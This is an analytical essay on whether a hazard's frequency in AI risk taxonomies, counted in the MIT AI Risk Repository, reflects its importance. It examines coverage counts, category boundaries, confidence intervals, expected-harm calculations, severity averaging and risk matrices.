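# Whether a hazard's frequency in AI risk taxonomies tracks its importance

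## AI risk taxonomies and the counts made from them

An AI risk taxonomy is a published document that sorts the risks of AI into named categories. Some authors call theirs a framework or a classification, but the difference in name matters little. Many taxonomies have two levels, with narrower risks grouped under a few broad headings such as misuse or privacy.

Governments, companies, research groups and individual academics write taxonomies for different purposes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), a notice from the maintainers of a public database of taxonomies, describes nine additions. One is a discussion paper that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote to inform policymakers before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Stanley and Lettie (2024), writing for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, identified risks from 135 real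 incidents with chatbots and linked those risks to countermeasures. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI (2025) set out a six-stage procedure for managing the risks of general-purpose models. The first stage is a taxonomy that divides the risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Anwar and colleagues (2024) set a research agenda for the safety of large language models and presented the risks as reasons to work on 18 open problems.

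Writers on the subject often use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. A hazard is a source of possible harm, a harm is the damage someone suffers, and a risk is the possibility that a hazard will lead to harm. For example, if a company trains a model to sort job applications using its own past hiring decisions, and those decisions favoured men, the biased model is a hazard even before anyone uses it. The harm occurs when a qualified woman loses a job she would otherwise have got. The risk is the possibility of that outcome, which the company can lower without changing the model, for instance by having a person read every application the model rejects.

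### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Taxonomies are hard to compare because their authors use terms differently. One may use "privacy" for a model leaking personal details from its training data, and another for freedom from government surveillance. Authors also give the same problem different names. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and several other organisations therefore collected the existing taxonomies in a database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, and re-sorted their contents under a single set of headings. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, reports that the database now contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents.

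The 74 documents comprise 25 peer-reviewed articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports, and all but five appeared after 2020. The insurer Allianz, IBM and the US standards agency NIST each wrote one. Twenty-seven contain no definition of the kind of AI they cover. Another 13 are about large language models, 10 are about generative AI, and four are about artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical or future systems with abilities as broad as a person's.

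The first 43 documents came from a systematic search. In April 2024 the team queried Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. It then checked the reference lists of the documents it had found, looked through later papers that cited them, and asked experts what was missing. This produced 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of them by title and abstract, using software that learns from their decisions to put the likeliest candidates first, and stopped once nothing relevant was appearing. They assessed the full text of 91 documents. Of the 43 they kept, 21 came from the database search itself, 13 from citations, and nine from experts. The team added the remaining 31 documents later, from 122 that people recommended between May 2024 and December 2025.

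From each document the authors copied out the categories of risk as the original writers had presented them. To sort these they used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. The researcher picks an existing scheme, files as much under it as will go, revises the scheme to take in what is left over, and repeats until the leftovers run out. Slattery and colleagues began with six areas of risk that Weidinger and colleagues had drawn up for language models in 2022. The risks that would not fit mostly concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and races between developers or other breakdowns of governance, so the scheme grew to hold them. It ended with seven domains:

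1. Discrimination and toxicity (unfair treatment and abusive output)
2. Privacy and security (leaked data and attacks on AI systems)
3. Misinformation (false output and the loss of shared facts)
4. Malicious actors and misuse (propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons and fraud)
5. Human-computer interaction (misplaced trust in AI and loss of autonomy)
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm (such as inequality, racing between developers and energy use)
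7. AI system safety, failures and limitations (such as unreliable systems and ones that pursue their own goals)

The domains divide into 24 subdomains. Each subdomain is a named kind of problem, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and reviewers usually count by subdomain. Of the 1,725 risks, 1,506 could be placed in the scheme. The rest lacked detail or did not meet the definition of a risk. A second classification sorts the risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is done on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use.

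Some of the subdomains are easy to confuse. "False or misleading information" covers errors a system makes inadvertently, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot, while deliberate propaganda belongs under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". "Unfair discrimination" covers decisions and portrayals that disadvantage a group, while "unequal performance across groups" covers systems that work less well for some people, such as a language model that performs worse for speakers of languages that were scarce in its training data. Using AI to build a weapon falls under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", but a model's ability to help build one is a "dangerous capability", whoever uses the model.

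The subdomains also mix hazards in the strict sense, such as dangerous capabilities, with harms, such as environmental harm. Governance failure is a condition that allows other hazards to do damage, so it doesn't quite fit either category. The word "hazard" can cover all 24 subdomains only if it is used loosely.

### How often each subdomain appears

The simplest count to make from the repository is the document share, the percentage of taxonomies that list a subdomain at least once. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, the preprint of the journal article, which they have since brought up to date, include a grid of the 74 documents against the 24 subdomains, with a cross wherever a document covers a subdomain. The table below gives the number of crosses in each column. The first digit of each number is the domain. (Readers who go on to the live database should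 know that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, its home page, has 4.2 and 4.3 the other way round.)

| Subdomain | What it covers | Documents (of 74) | Document share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment or portrayal by race, gender or similar traits | 45 | 61% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Use of AI to attack computers, or to make or use weapons | 43 | 58% |
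| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 41 | 55% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail at their task or in unfamiliar conditions | 39 | 53% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Use of AI for propaganda, censorship or mass monitoring | 36 | 49% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against what designers or users want | 35 | 47% |
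| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Lost jobs, worse jobs, wider gaps in income | 31 | 42% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Control and gains in the hands of a few firms or states | 29 | 39% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Inadvertent errors that people may believe | 27 | 36% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Use of AI to cheat, impersonate or blackmail | 27 | 36% |
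| 6.6 Environmental harm | Energy use, emissions and materials | 27 | 36% |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Flaws that let attackers into an AI system | 25 | 34% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Key decisions passing from people to machines | 25 | 34% |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Hateful, violent or otherwise abusive output | 24 | 32% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in AI, or dependence on it | 24 | 32% |
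| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Synthetic work displacing art, writing or code by people | 23 | 31% |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that nobody can explain or check | 22 | 30% |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Rules and oversight that lag behind the technology | 20 | 27% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception or cyber-offence | 19 | 26% |
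| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Races that push developers or states to cut corners | 14 | 19% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work less well for some people | 12 | 16% |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Filter bubbles and the loss of shared facts | 12 | 16% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or chain failures among AI systems | 5 | 7% |
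| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | The treatment of AI systems that might be sentient | 2 | 3% |

These figures are accurate to within a few percentage points. Two of the documents have no crosses because the coders found nothing in them to code. Leaving those two out would raise the top share from 61% to 63%. The summary percentages in the preprint also differ from the count of crosses by up to about three points. The order of neighbouring rows therefore means little, but differences this small could not close the gap between unfair discrimination at the top of the table, with 45 documents, and AI welfare at the bottom, with two, Meek (2016) and Uuk (2025).

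Counts by domain can hide how rarely some subdomains appear. Over 75% of the documents list at least one risk under AI system safety, failures and limitations, but that domain contains the two rarest subdomains, multi-agent risks and AI welfare. Its total is high largely because of ordinary unreliability and systems that pursue conflicting goals, each of which appears in about half the documents. The seven domain totals don't show that 69 of the 74 documents omit multi-agent risks.

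Low shares are also normal. Slattery and colleagues report that a document covers about eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and that none covers them all. Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) cover the most, with 20. Hammond and colleagues (2025) cover only one, multi-agent risks, the subject of their report. Only 13 documents cover more than half of the subdomains. Since the average document covers about a third of the subdomains, the average subdomain appears in about a third of the documents, which is the baseline for judging any subdomain's share. Environmental harm, at 36%, is close to average. Five subdomains appear in less than a quarter of the documents: competitive dynamics, unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, multi-agent risks and AI welfare.

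Each subdomain's share of documents changes as the repository grows. The first version, which MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) announced in 2024, held 43 documents and had 23 subdomains, because multi-agent risks did not yet have their own. Competitive dynamics appeared in 12% of documents then, compared with 19% now. The fullest taxonomy in that version covered 16 of the 23 subdomains. AI welfare ranked last then too, appearing in one document.

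The table shows that unfair discrimination appears in about twenty times as many taxonomies as AI welfare, and in nine times as many as multi-agent risks, but it doesn't measure how bad or how likely any of these hazards would be. Slattery and colleagues did not set out to measure either, although they suggest that future taxonomies may need to make room for the rare categories. Their collaborator Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT FutureTech research group, described the project's purpose conditionally in the 2024 announcement: if everyone focuses on one type of risk and overlooks others "of similar importance", people should notice and respond. Whether the rarely listed hazards are as important as the common ones is a separate question from how many taxonomies list them.

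## What a coverage count measures

A coverage count can take either of two forms, and the two can rank the same hazards differently. One counts documents and the other counts the entries inside them:

- **Document share** = taxonomies with at least one entry for the hazard ÷ all taxonomies
- **Item share** = entries for the hazard in all taxonomies ÷ all entries in all taxonomies

In the MIT repository, a hazard's document share is out of 74 documents, and its item share is out of the 1,506 entries that the coders could place in the scheme. A taxonomy adds one to a hazard's document count whether it gives the hazard one line or twenty. Every line counts in the item share, so a taxonomy with a long list has more influence than one with a short list.

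### Documents and items

Slattery and colleagues give both shares for every subdomain, and the table below shows six of them. Multiplying the item share by 1,506 gives the approximate number of entries. Dividing that by the number of documents that mention the hazard shows how finely a typical one subdivides it. The last two columns are rough because the item shares are rounded to whole percentages.

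| Subdomain | Documents (of 74) | Item share | Entries | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 45 | 6% | about 90 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 43 | 5% | about 75 | 2 |
| False or misleading information | 27 | 3% | about 45 | 2 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 24 | 8% | about 120 | 5 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5 | 3% | about 45 | 9 |
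| AI welfare and rights | 2 | under 1% | about 3 | 1 or 2 |

(The figure of three for AI welfare is an inference. When Slattery and colleagues break its entries down by cause, every percentage is a multiple of a third.)

Toxic content ties with lack of capability or robustness for the highest item share, yet 13 subdomains appear in more documents, probably because toxic content is easy to subdivide. A taxonomy that lists hate speech, extremism and sexual material separately contributes three entries instead of the one it would contribute by listing only "harmful output". Multi-agent risks show the same effect more strongly. They are the second-rarest subdomain by document share, but by item share they rank above five subdomains and tie with false or misleading information, which more than five times as many documents mention. Many of the 45 multi-agent entries probably come from Hammond and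 colleagues' report, which covers only multi-agent risks.

A hazard's share of entries can also shift as the repository grows, even when its share of documents barely changes. Between the first version of the repository and the current one, unfair discrimination fell from 8% of entries to 6%, while its published document share stayed at 63%. Toxic content rose from 6% of entries to 8%, while its document share fell by a point. A few documents with long lists of risks can cause such shifts. The nine documents added in December 2025 contributed about 200 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, or roughly 22 each.

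Comparing one hazard's share of documents with another's share of risk entries can exaggerate the gap between them. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), an article and interview about the first version, contrasts AI system safety, failures and limitations, covered in "76% of documents", with AI welfare and rights, at "<1% of risks". These figures suggest a gap of more than 76 to 1. The gap is smaller when both figures use the same base: 76% against 2% of documents, or 24% against less than 1% of entries. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, gives the 2% figure later in the same interview. The article also compares a whole domain with one of its parts, since AI welfare is a subdomain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. Among the subdomains, lack of capability or robustness appeared in 59% of the first version's documents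 and AI welfare in 2%. AI welfare is rare on all of these measures, but the size of the gap depends on which figures are compared.

The document share is the better measure of how many authors mention a hazard, since no single author can inflate it. But it gives every document the same weight. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper on language models, which had 1,106 Google Scholar citations by November 2025, counts as much as a paper with none. Weighting by citations would not raise the share of the rarest hazards, multi-agent risks and AI welfare, because none of the 20 most cited taxonomies in the repository lists either.

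### Where one category stops and the next begins

Both shares depend on how the subject is divided into categories. A merged category's document count is the sum of the two original counts minus the number of documents that list both. A category therefore appears in at least as many documents as any of its parts, whether it was formed by merging them or is later split into them.

An earlier draft of the repository's scheme had a single subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals and AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities. In the last round of revision, Slattery and colleagues split it because one is about how a system behaves and the other is about what it can do. The two subdomains now appear in 35 and 19 documents, and 17 documents list both, so merging them again would give 35 + 19 − 17 = 37 documents. The merged category would rank fifth, just ahead of disinformation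 and surveillance with 36, whereas AI pursuing its own goals now ranks sixth. Dangerous capabilities, which at 26% looks like a hazard that most authors overlook, would no longer have a separate row.

Larger merges can change the top of the ranking. The repository divides deliberate misuse into three subdomains, for influence at scale, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. Fifty-two documents have a cross in at least one of the three, so a single "misuse" category would take first place from unfair discrimination, which has 45. Splitting a subdomain can also change the list. One draft had a separate subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, which a later draft folded into cyberattacks and weapons. Had the team kept it separate, the list would have had one more row, quite possibly a low one, and the count for cyberattacks and weapons would have stayed at 43 or fallen.

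All 12 documents that list unequal performance across groups also list unfair discrimination. (One of those crosses is missing from the printed grid, but its row total implies it.) Merging the two hazards would leave the count for unfair discrimination at 45 and remove a seemingly neglected hazard from the bottom of the table. They are kept apart partly because Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, the scheme's starting point, already had a separate line for models that work less well in some languages and for some social groups.

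Some hazards have no row. Coghlan and Parker's 2023 paper, one of the 74, systematically describes how AI harms nonhuman animals, but the scheme has no category for animals, and the paper's only cross is under environmental harm. The counts therefore don't show how many taxonomies mention animals, and a reader who looked for the topic among the 24 subdomains might conclude that none do.

Category boundaries may move again. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced that quarterly updates would include changes in risk definitions prompted by newly added frameworks. Anyone comparing a hazard's share across versions should first check that the category still covers the same things.

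### How the coders filed each entry

Many entries fit more than one subdomain, but Slattery and colleagues put each in the single most relevant one. For example, a criminal might clone a woman's voice and phone her father for money. The repository's description of disinformation and influence at scale mentions phishing with the cloned voice of a loved one, and its description of fraud mentions scammers who pose as a trusted contact. A coder has to choose one subdomain, and the entry isn't counted in the other. If the document has no other entry in the subdomain that wasn't chosen, the document isn't counted there either.

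The rule is useful because it keeps one broad entry from inflating half a dozen counts, but it probably undercounts some hazards more than others. Authors often describe competition between developers as a cause of something else, as when a firm in a hurry releases an unreliable product. A coder could reasonably file that entry under lack of robustness, and it would then not count toward competitive dynamics, even though the author plainly had competition in mind. Hazards that authors treat as outcomes in their own right, such as leaks of personal data, are less likely to be undercounted in this way.

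Three members of the team coded the entries, but only one person coded each entry, bringing doubtful cases to the others. In the first version, a single author coded all 777 entries. The team tested agreement earlier, when deciding which documents to include. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 trial records and on every full text they both read. Those figures don't measure whether two people would put the same entry in the same subdomain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding everything twice would have reduced the risk of error, and that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the scheme reliably.

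A coding disagreement over one document hardly matters for the common hazards. If a second coder added or removed one document, the count for unfair discrimination would change by about 2%, while the count for AI welfare would rise or fall by half.

The coders also left 219 entries, or 13%, out of the scheme because they were too vague or not really risks. The team gave two examples of entries it set aside when sorting the same set by cause. One, "governance - regulation", did not explain how regulation was a risk, and the other, "damage to political and economic institutions", was too broad to code. If these are typical, the omitted entries are mainly about political and institutional hazards, which authors tend to describe loosely, and the counts for governance failure and power centralization are somewhat too low. The count for AI welfare is less likely to be too low, since authors who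 mention the treatment of sentient machines are usually specific enough for their entries to be coded.

### Which documents could enter

A document qualified if its main purpose was to propose a new classification of AI risks that applied across places and industries. Slattery and colleagues excluded several kinds of text:

- documents about one category of risk, such as a paper solely on types of unfair decision-making
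- documents about one sector, one location or one tool, such as the image generator DALL-E
- documents that discuss someone else's classification without proposing their own
- documents about abstract sources of risk, or about how to carry out a risk assessment
- book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols
- anything not in English

These are sensible rules for building a common set of headings. A paper that sorts unfair decisions into ten types doesn't help decide whether privacy and misinformation belong together. But the resulting collection is less suited to judging how much attention a hazard gets, because the first rule removes the documents that give one hazard the most attention. A hazard could have its own journals and conferences and still score low if general taxonomies leave it out. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 preprint by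 Long, Sebo and colleagues, as a reason to give AI welfare more room. It is not among the 74 documents, and the rule against single-category texts would exclude it.

The repository also excludes taxonomies limited to one sector. A detailed classification of the ways diagnostic software can fail patients would not qualify, however influential it was in hospitals. Slattery and colleagues advise readers with such narrow interests to use the specialised taxonomies instead. Because the repository also excludes secondary discussion, a government's list of AI risks counts once even if 50 companies adopt it.

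The database search narrowed the field further by returning only texts whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". It could miss work on whether AI systems have rights, because people who study that subject may never call it a risk. The language rule excluded texts that were not available in English, whatever country they came from. Of the 74 documents included, 11 have a corresponding author in China.

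The team preregistered its plan for the review and later added two of the exclusions, one for single-category documents and one for sources of risk and assessment procedures. It said it wanted to keep only the most relevant documents, and there is no sign that it was targeting any particular hazard. Even so, the exclusion of single-category documents affects how rare a hazard looks more directly than any other rule.

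The team also made an exception to this rule. An expert recommended Hammond and colleagues' single-topic report, and the team included it. Without that report, multi-agent risks would appear in four of 73 documents, or 5%, and their share of items would probably drop much further. If the team had made a similar exception for one report on AI welfare, that subdomain's count would have risen from two to three.

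### What two or five documents out of 74 can show

Any calculation on counts this small should start from the crosses in the grid and state its base, because the published percentages do not all use the right one. In the supplementary table that sorts documents by cause, Slattery and colleagues give nine counts out of 74 as percentages, and all nine percentages are wrong. For example, they give 65 of 74 as 85%, when it is 88%, and 46 of 74 as 59%, when it is 62%. Six of the nine would be right if there were 75 documents. Their summary of document shares by subdomain has a smaller problem of the same kind. Leaving out the two uncoded documents makes the base 72, but the published percentages fit 73.

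On a base of 74, AI welfare appears in 2.7% of documents and multi-agent risks in 6.8%. How far could chance account for such figures? Statisticians answer with a confidence interval, a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The simplest version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and it breaks down here: for 2 of 74 it runs from −1% to 6%, and a share cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share *p* in *n* documents, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

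(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 2/74 and *n* = 74, the interval has a centre of 5.0% and a half-width of 4.3 percentage points, so it runs from about 0.7% to 9.3%. For 5 of 74 documents, it runs from about 2.9% to 14.9%. For the 45 documents that list unfair discrimination, it runs from about 49% to 71%.

The gap between unfair discrimination and the two rarest hazards is therefore far too wide to be explained by which documents happened to be included. The order of those two, however, could easily be due to chance. One document (Uuk) lists both, one (Meek) lists only AI welfare, and four list only multi-agent risks. If each of the five documents that list only one were equally likely to list either, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time, so the counts are too weak to support an argument that relies on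 multi-agent risks being "twice as covered" as AI welfare.

Two documents in the repository list AI welfare, and that count needs no interval because its only uncertainty is possible coding errors. An interval makes sense when the 74 documents stand in for a larger group, such as all the broad taxonomies that qualify or the ones people will write next year. The calculation then assumes that the documents are independent draws from that group, which they are not. Only 21 came from the database search, while experts and other correspondents suggested 40, and documents that share authors or borrow from one another provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, by an amount that nobody has estimated.

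The larger group also changes over time. None of the first 43 documents has a cross for multi-agent risks, but three of the 22 added by March 2025 do, as do two of the nine added by December 2025. Together that is five of the 31 later documents, or 16%, which is above the top of the interval for the whole collection. Authors may have taken up the subject as systems that act with some independence came into use. But the subdomain did not exist when the team coded the first batch, so earlier entries on the subject may still be under other headings. The two explanations have different remedies, and only rereading the older documents would distinguish them. Until someone does that, 7% is a poor guide to how likely the next taxonomy is to include multi-agent risks.

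A document share measures how often a hazard has its own entry in broad, English-language classifications, worded specifically enough for a coder to match it to one of the repository's headings.

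## What makes a hazard important

The number of taxonomies that give a hazard its own entry doesn't measure how much harm it does, so a hazard can appear in most of them and still do little damage. Importance has to combine severity, which is how bad the harm is if it happens, with probability, which is how likely a harm of that severity is within a stated period. Neither is enough alone to compare a chatbot that often misstates a shop's opening hours, which does very little harm, with an AI-assisted pandemic, which might never happen but could kill millions.

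### Expected harm

The usual way to combine them is to multiply the loss in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

**Expected harm** = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first outcome, *L*₁ is the loss if it occurs, and so on. The outcomes must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model has a 90% chance of causing no deaths next year, a 9% chance of causing 10 and a 1% chance of causing 200. The expected harm is 0 + 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 deaths, and the least likely outcome contributes more than two-thirds of it. Someone who thinks disasters are worse than their expected harm can give the largest losses extra weight, but still needs the same probabilities and losses.

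Official guidance on managing risk uses the same two factors but is less definite about how to combine them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and calls for the most urgent attention to the highest risks. Another chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), recommends that organisations record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact and begin measuring with the most significant risks. It lets them choose which risks to treat first based on impact, likelihood, or "available resources or methods", the last of which concerns tractability rather than importance.

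Under the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, an organisation sets its own criteria, including how it will measure likelihood and consequences. It then analyses each risk and compares the result with those criteria to decide whether to act. An organisation could follow the standard and rank its risks by expected harm, or by the worst case it can imagine. The 2018 text contains no rule that organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, although *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributes that rule to it.

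ISO also defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. A bank that follows the standard should consider its stakeholders' views, but it could still rank job losses across the economy well below fraud against its own customers. A company's list of its top risks therefore may not reflect how important each hazard is to society.

### Why an average severity score is not expected harm

Experts can seldom estimate deaths or dollar losses for every outcome, so surveys often ask them to rate severity on a scale. Saeri and colleagues used five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and had each expert spread 100 percentage points across them. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives each hazard an "expected severity", the average of the level numbers weighted by those percentages.

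The calculation looks like the formula for expected harm, but it has level numbers where the losses should be. The scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers put the levels in order without saying how far apart they are. Consider two hazards, one certain to reach level 3 and the other with even odds of level 1 and level 5:

| | Level 1 (no deaths) | Level 3 (50 deaths) | Level 5 (1,000,000 deaths) | Mean score | Expected deaths |
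|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 50 |
| Hazard B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 3 | 500,000 |

A and B get the same score, although B's expected death toll is 10,000 times A's. The losses in the example fit the definitions Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, in which level 1 means no deaths, level 3 means 1 to 99, and level 5 means more than a million.

Averaging severity levels can also rank hazards in the opposite order from their expected deaths. MIT FutureTech illustrates its method with a hazard that has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5. Its mean level is 2.55, below hazard A's 3. But if levels 3, 4 and 5 mean 50, 10,000 and 1 million deaths, and lower levels mean none, the expected toll is 15 + 1,500 + 50,000 = 51,515 deaths, about a thousand times A's. Level 5 accounts for 97% of those deaths but only 0.25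 of the 2.55 points.

The averages are misleading because each level on such scales covers losses many times larger than the level below. In the experts' definitions, the upper limit for financial loss rises 100-fold with each level, from $10,000 at level 1 to $10 billion at level 4. An average of the levels therefore tracks the geometric mean of the losses, which gives much less weight to extreme losses than the ordinary mean does. If a hazard is equally likely to cause a loss of $1,000 or $1 trillion, the ordinary mean is about $500 billion, but the geometric mean is about $32 million, which falls in level 3.

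Replacing the level numbers with losses helps, but level 5 has no upper limit. It includes both an event that kills a million people and one that kills everybody, so two hazards with the same chance of reaching it could differ several thousandfold in expected deaths. An average score is most reliable when the hazards have similarly shaped distributions, since a hazard whose whole distribution is higher will usually have both a higher score and a higher expected harm. It is least reliable for comparing frequent, moderate harms with rare, enormous ones, a comparison people often want to make about AI. Saeri and colleagues also give each hazard's probability of reaching level 5, which recovers some of the information lost in the average.

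### Risk matrices

Many organisations simplify further and use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label such as "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made four criticisms of these grids:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%, and it can give very different risks the same rating.
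- It can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.
- Its categories are too crude to guide spending on countermeasures.
- Users must interpret the categories, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

The second problem is worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a four-cell matrix, in which a hazard rates as low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose that both quantities run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 rates as medium, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with frequency and severity of 0.375 rates as low, but its risk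 is 0.141. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every low one, so using the ratings to choose the riskier of a medium and a low hazard would be worse than choosing at random.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tested for this problem with 12 infections that patients can catch from transfused blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition on which Cox's argument depends. The matrix rated risks that differed a thousandfold as "low", but it ranked no smaller risk above a larger one until the team added invented data points that followed the same trend. They concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the problem was limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. This was an easy test because blood services had already reduced the worst risks, which left the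 high-risk cells empty.

People who use matrices make modest claims for them. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrix* recommends them as a quick way to direct attention to the most significant issues. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts all of Cox's points but replies that any tool would struggle to compare most pairs of hazards. Talbot argues that a risk in the top ten needs attention and that it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot also thinks most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix alone, without clear definitions of each risk or a cost-benefit analysis.

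However, Talbot's own example shows how easily the scores can mislead. It adds the likelihood score to the severity score, and Talbot wrongly says that multiplying them would give the same priorities. Adding ranks a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 above one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 (6 against 5), but multiplying ranks it below (5 against 6).

Adding the scores is the right choice if each step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) recommends scales of this kind, which separate large risks from small ones better than evenly spaced scales do. The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre built a similar matrix whose cells grow with the risk. Its leaflet about the design, *Which risk should I fix?*, reports that people who used the matrix got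 only 11 of 18 comparison questions right.

A single matrix cell represents one likelihood and one severity, so even with better scales it can't represent a hazard with several possible outcomes. Talbot suggests splitting such a hazard, so that a wet kitchen floor becomes three risks: a minor injury, a major injury and a death. Each risk is one term in the expected-harm formula, so the three still have to be added up. But according to ISO's guidance on assessment techniques, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, risks in a matrix can't be added up, because no particular number of low risks equals a medium one.

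Some critics would drop matrices altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults and recommends fully quantitative methods. A paper summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. The best defence of matrices is that data are usually scarce, as they are for new AI hazards. But an expert who can choose between "unlikely" and "possible" can usually also give a range of percentages, which others can then check or dispute. A matrix may be good enough for deciding what to discuss at a meeting, but matrices are bad at comparing two hazards, which is necessary for claiming that a rarely listed hazard matters more than a commonly listed one.

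### The time horizon

Even a careful estimate of expected harm depends on the period it covers. If a disaster has a constant 1% chance each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − 0.99^*T*, which is about 5% over five years and 39% over fifty.

A longer horizon can also change how hazards rank. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, while another kills nobody for ten years and then has a 1% chance each year of causing a single disaster with a million deaths. Over five years the expected tolls are 500 and zero. Over twenty years they are 2,000 and about 96,000. Both rankings are correct for their horizons, but the longer one gives more weight to hazards that depend on AI systems nobody has built yet, relative to those that already do damage.

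Saeri and colleagues chose five years, from late 2025 to late 2030, so that experts could draw on visible trends and still allow for sudden advances in AI. They also cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century, and tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030, under a stricter definition than their own. If the century figure is compared with a five-year figure for another hazard, the difference partly reflects the time horizon. ISO lists time-related factors among the things an organisation should settle when setting its criteria, but Talbot concedes that ordinary risk matrices leave them out.

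### Deaths, money and democratic norms

Hazards also do different kinds of harm. Fraud costs money, a failing medical device kills people, and propaganda can weaken elections. To rank them on one scale, someone has to decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. In the formula, each loss *L* becomes a weighted sum:

***L*** = *w*₁ × deaths + *w*₂ × dollars lost + *w*₃ × damage to democracy + …

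The weights (*w*) are value judgements. Data can show how many people a hazard is likely to kill, but not how many deaths are as bad as a rigged election. Damage to democracy also has no agreed unit.

A severity scale that covers several kinds of harm implicitly weights them against each other. Saeri and colleagues adapted earlier scales to define five levels of severity for ten areas of harm. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. If those are equally bad, each death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. Level 4 begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which makes each death equivalent to $1 million. Relative to money, a death therefore counts ten times as much at level 4 as at level 5, which is probably unintentional. Level 5 also includes global democratic collapse and permanent authoritarian rule, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian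 rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

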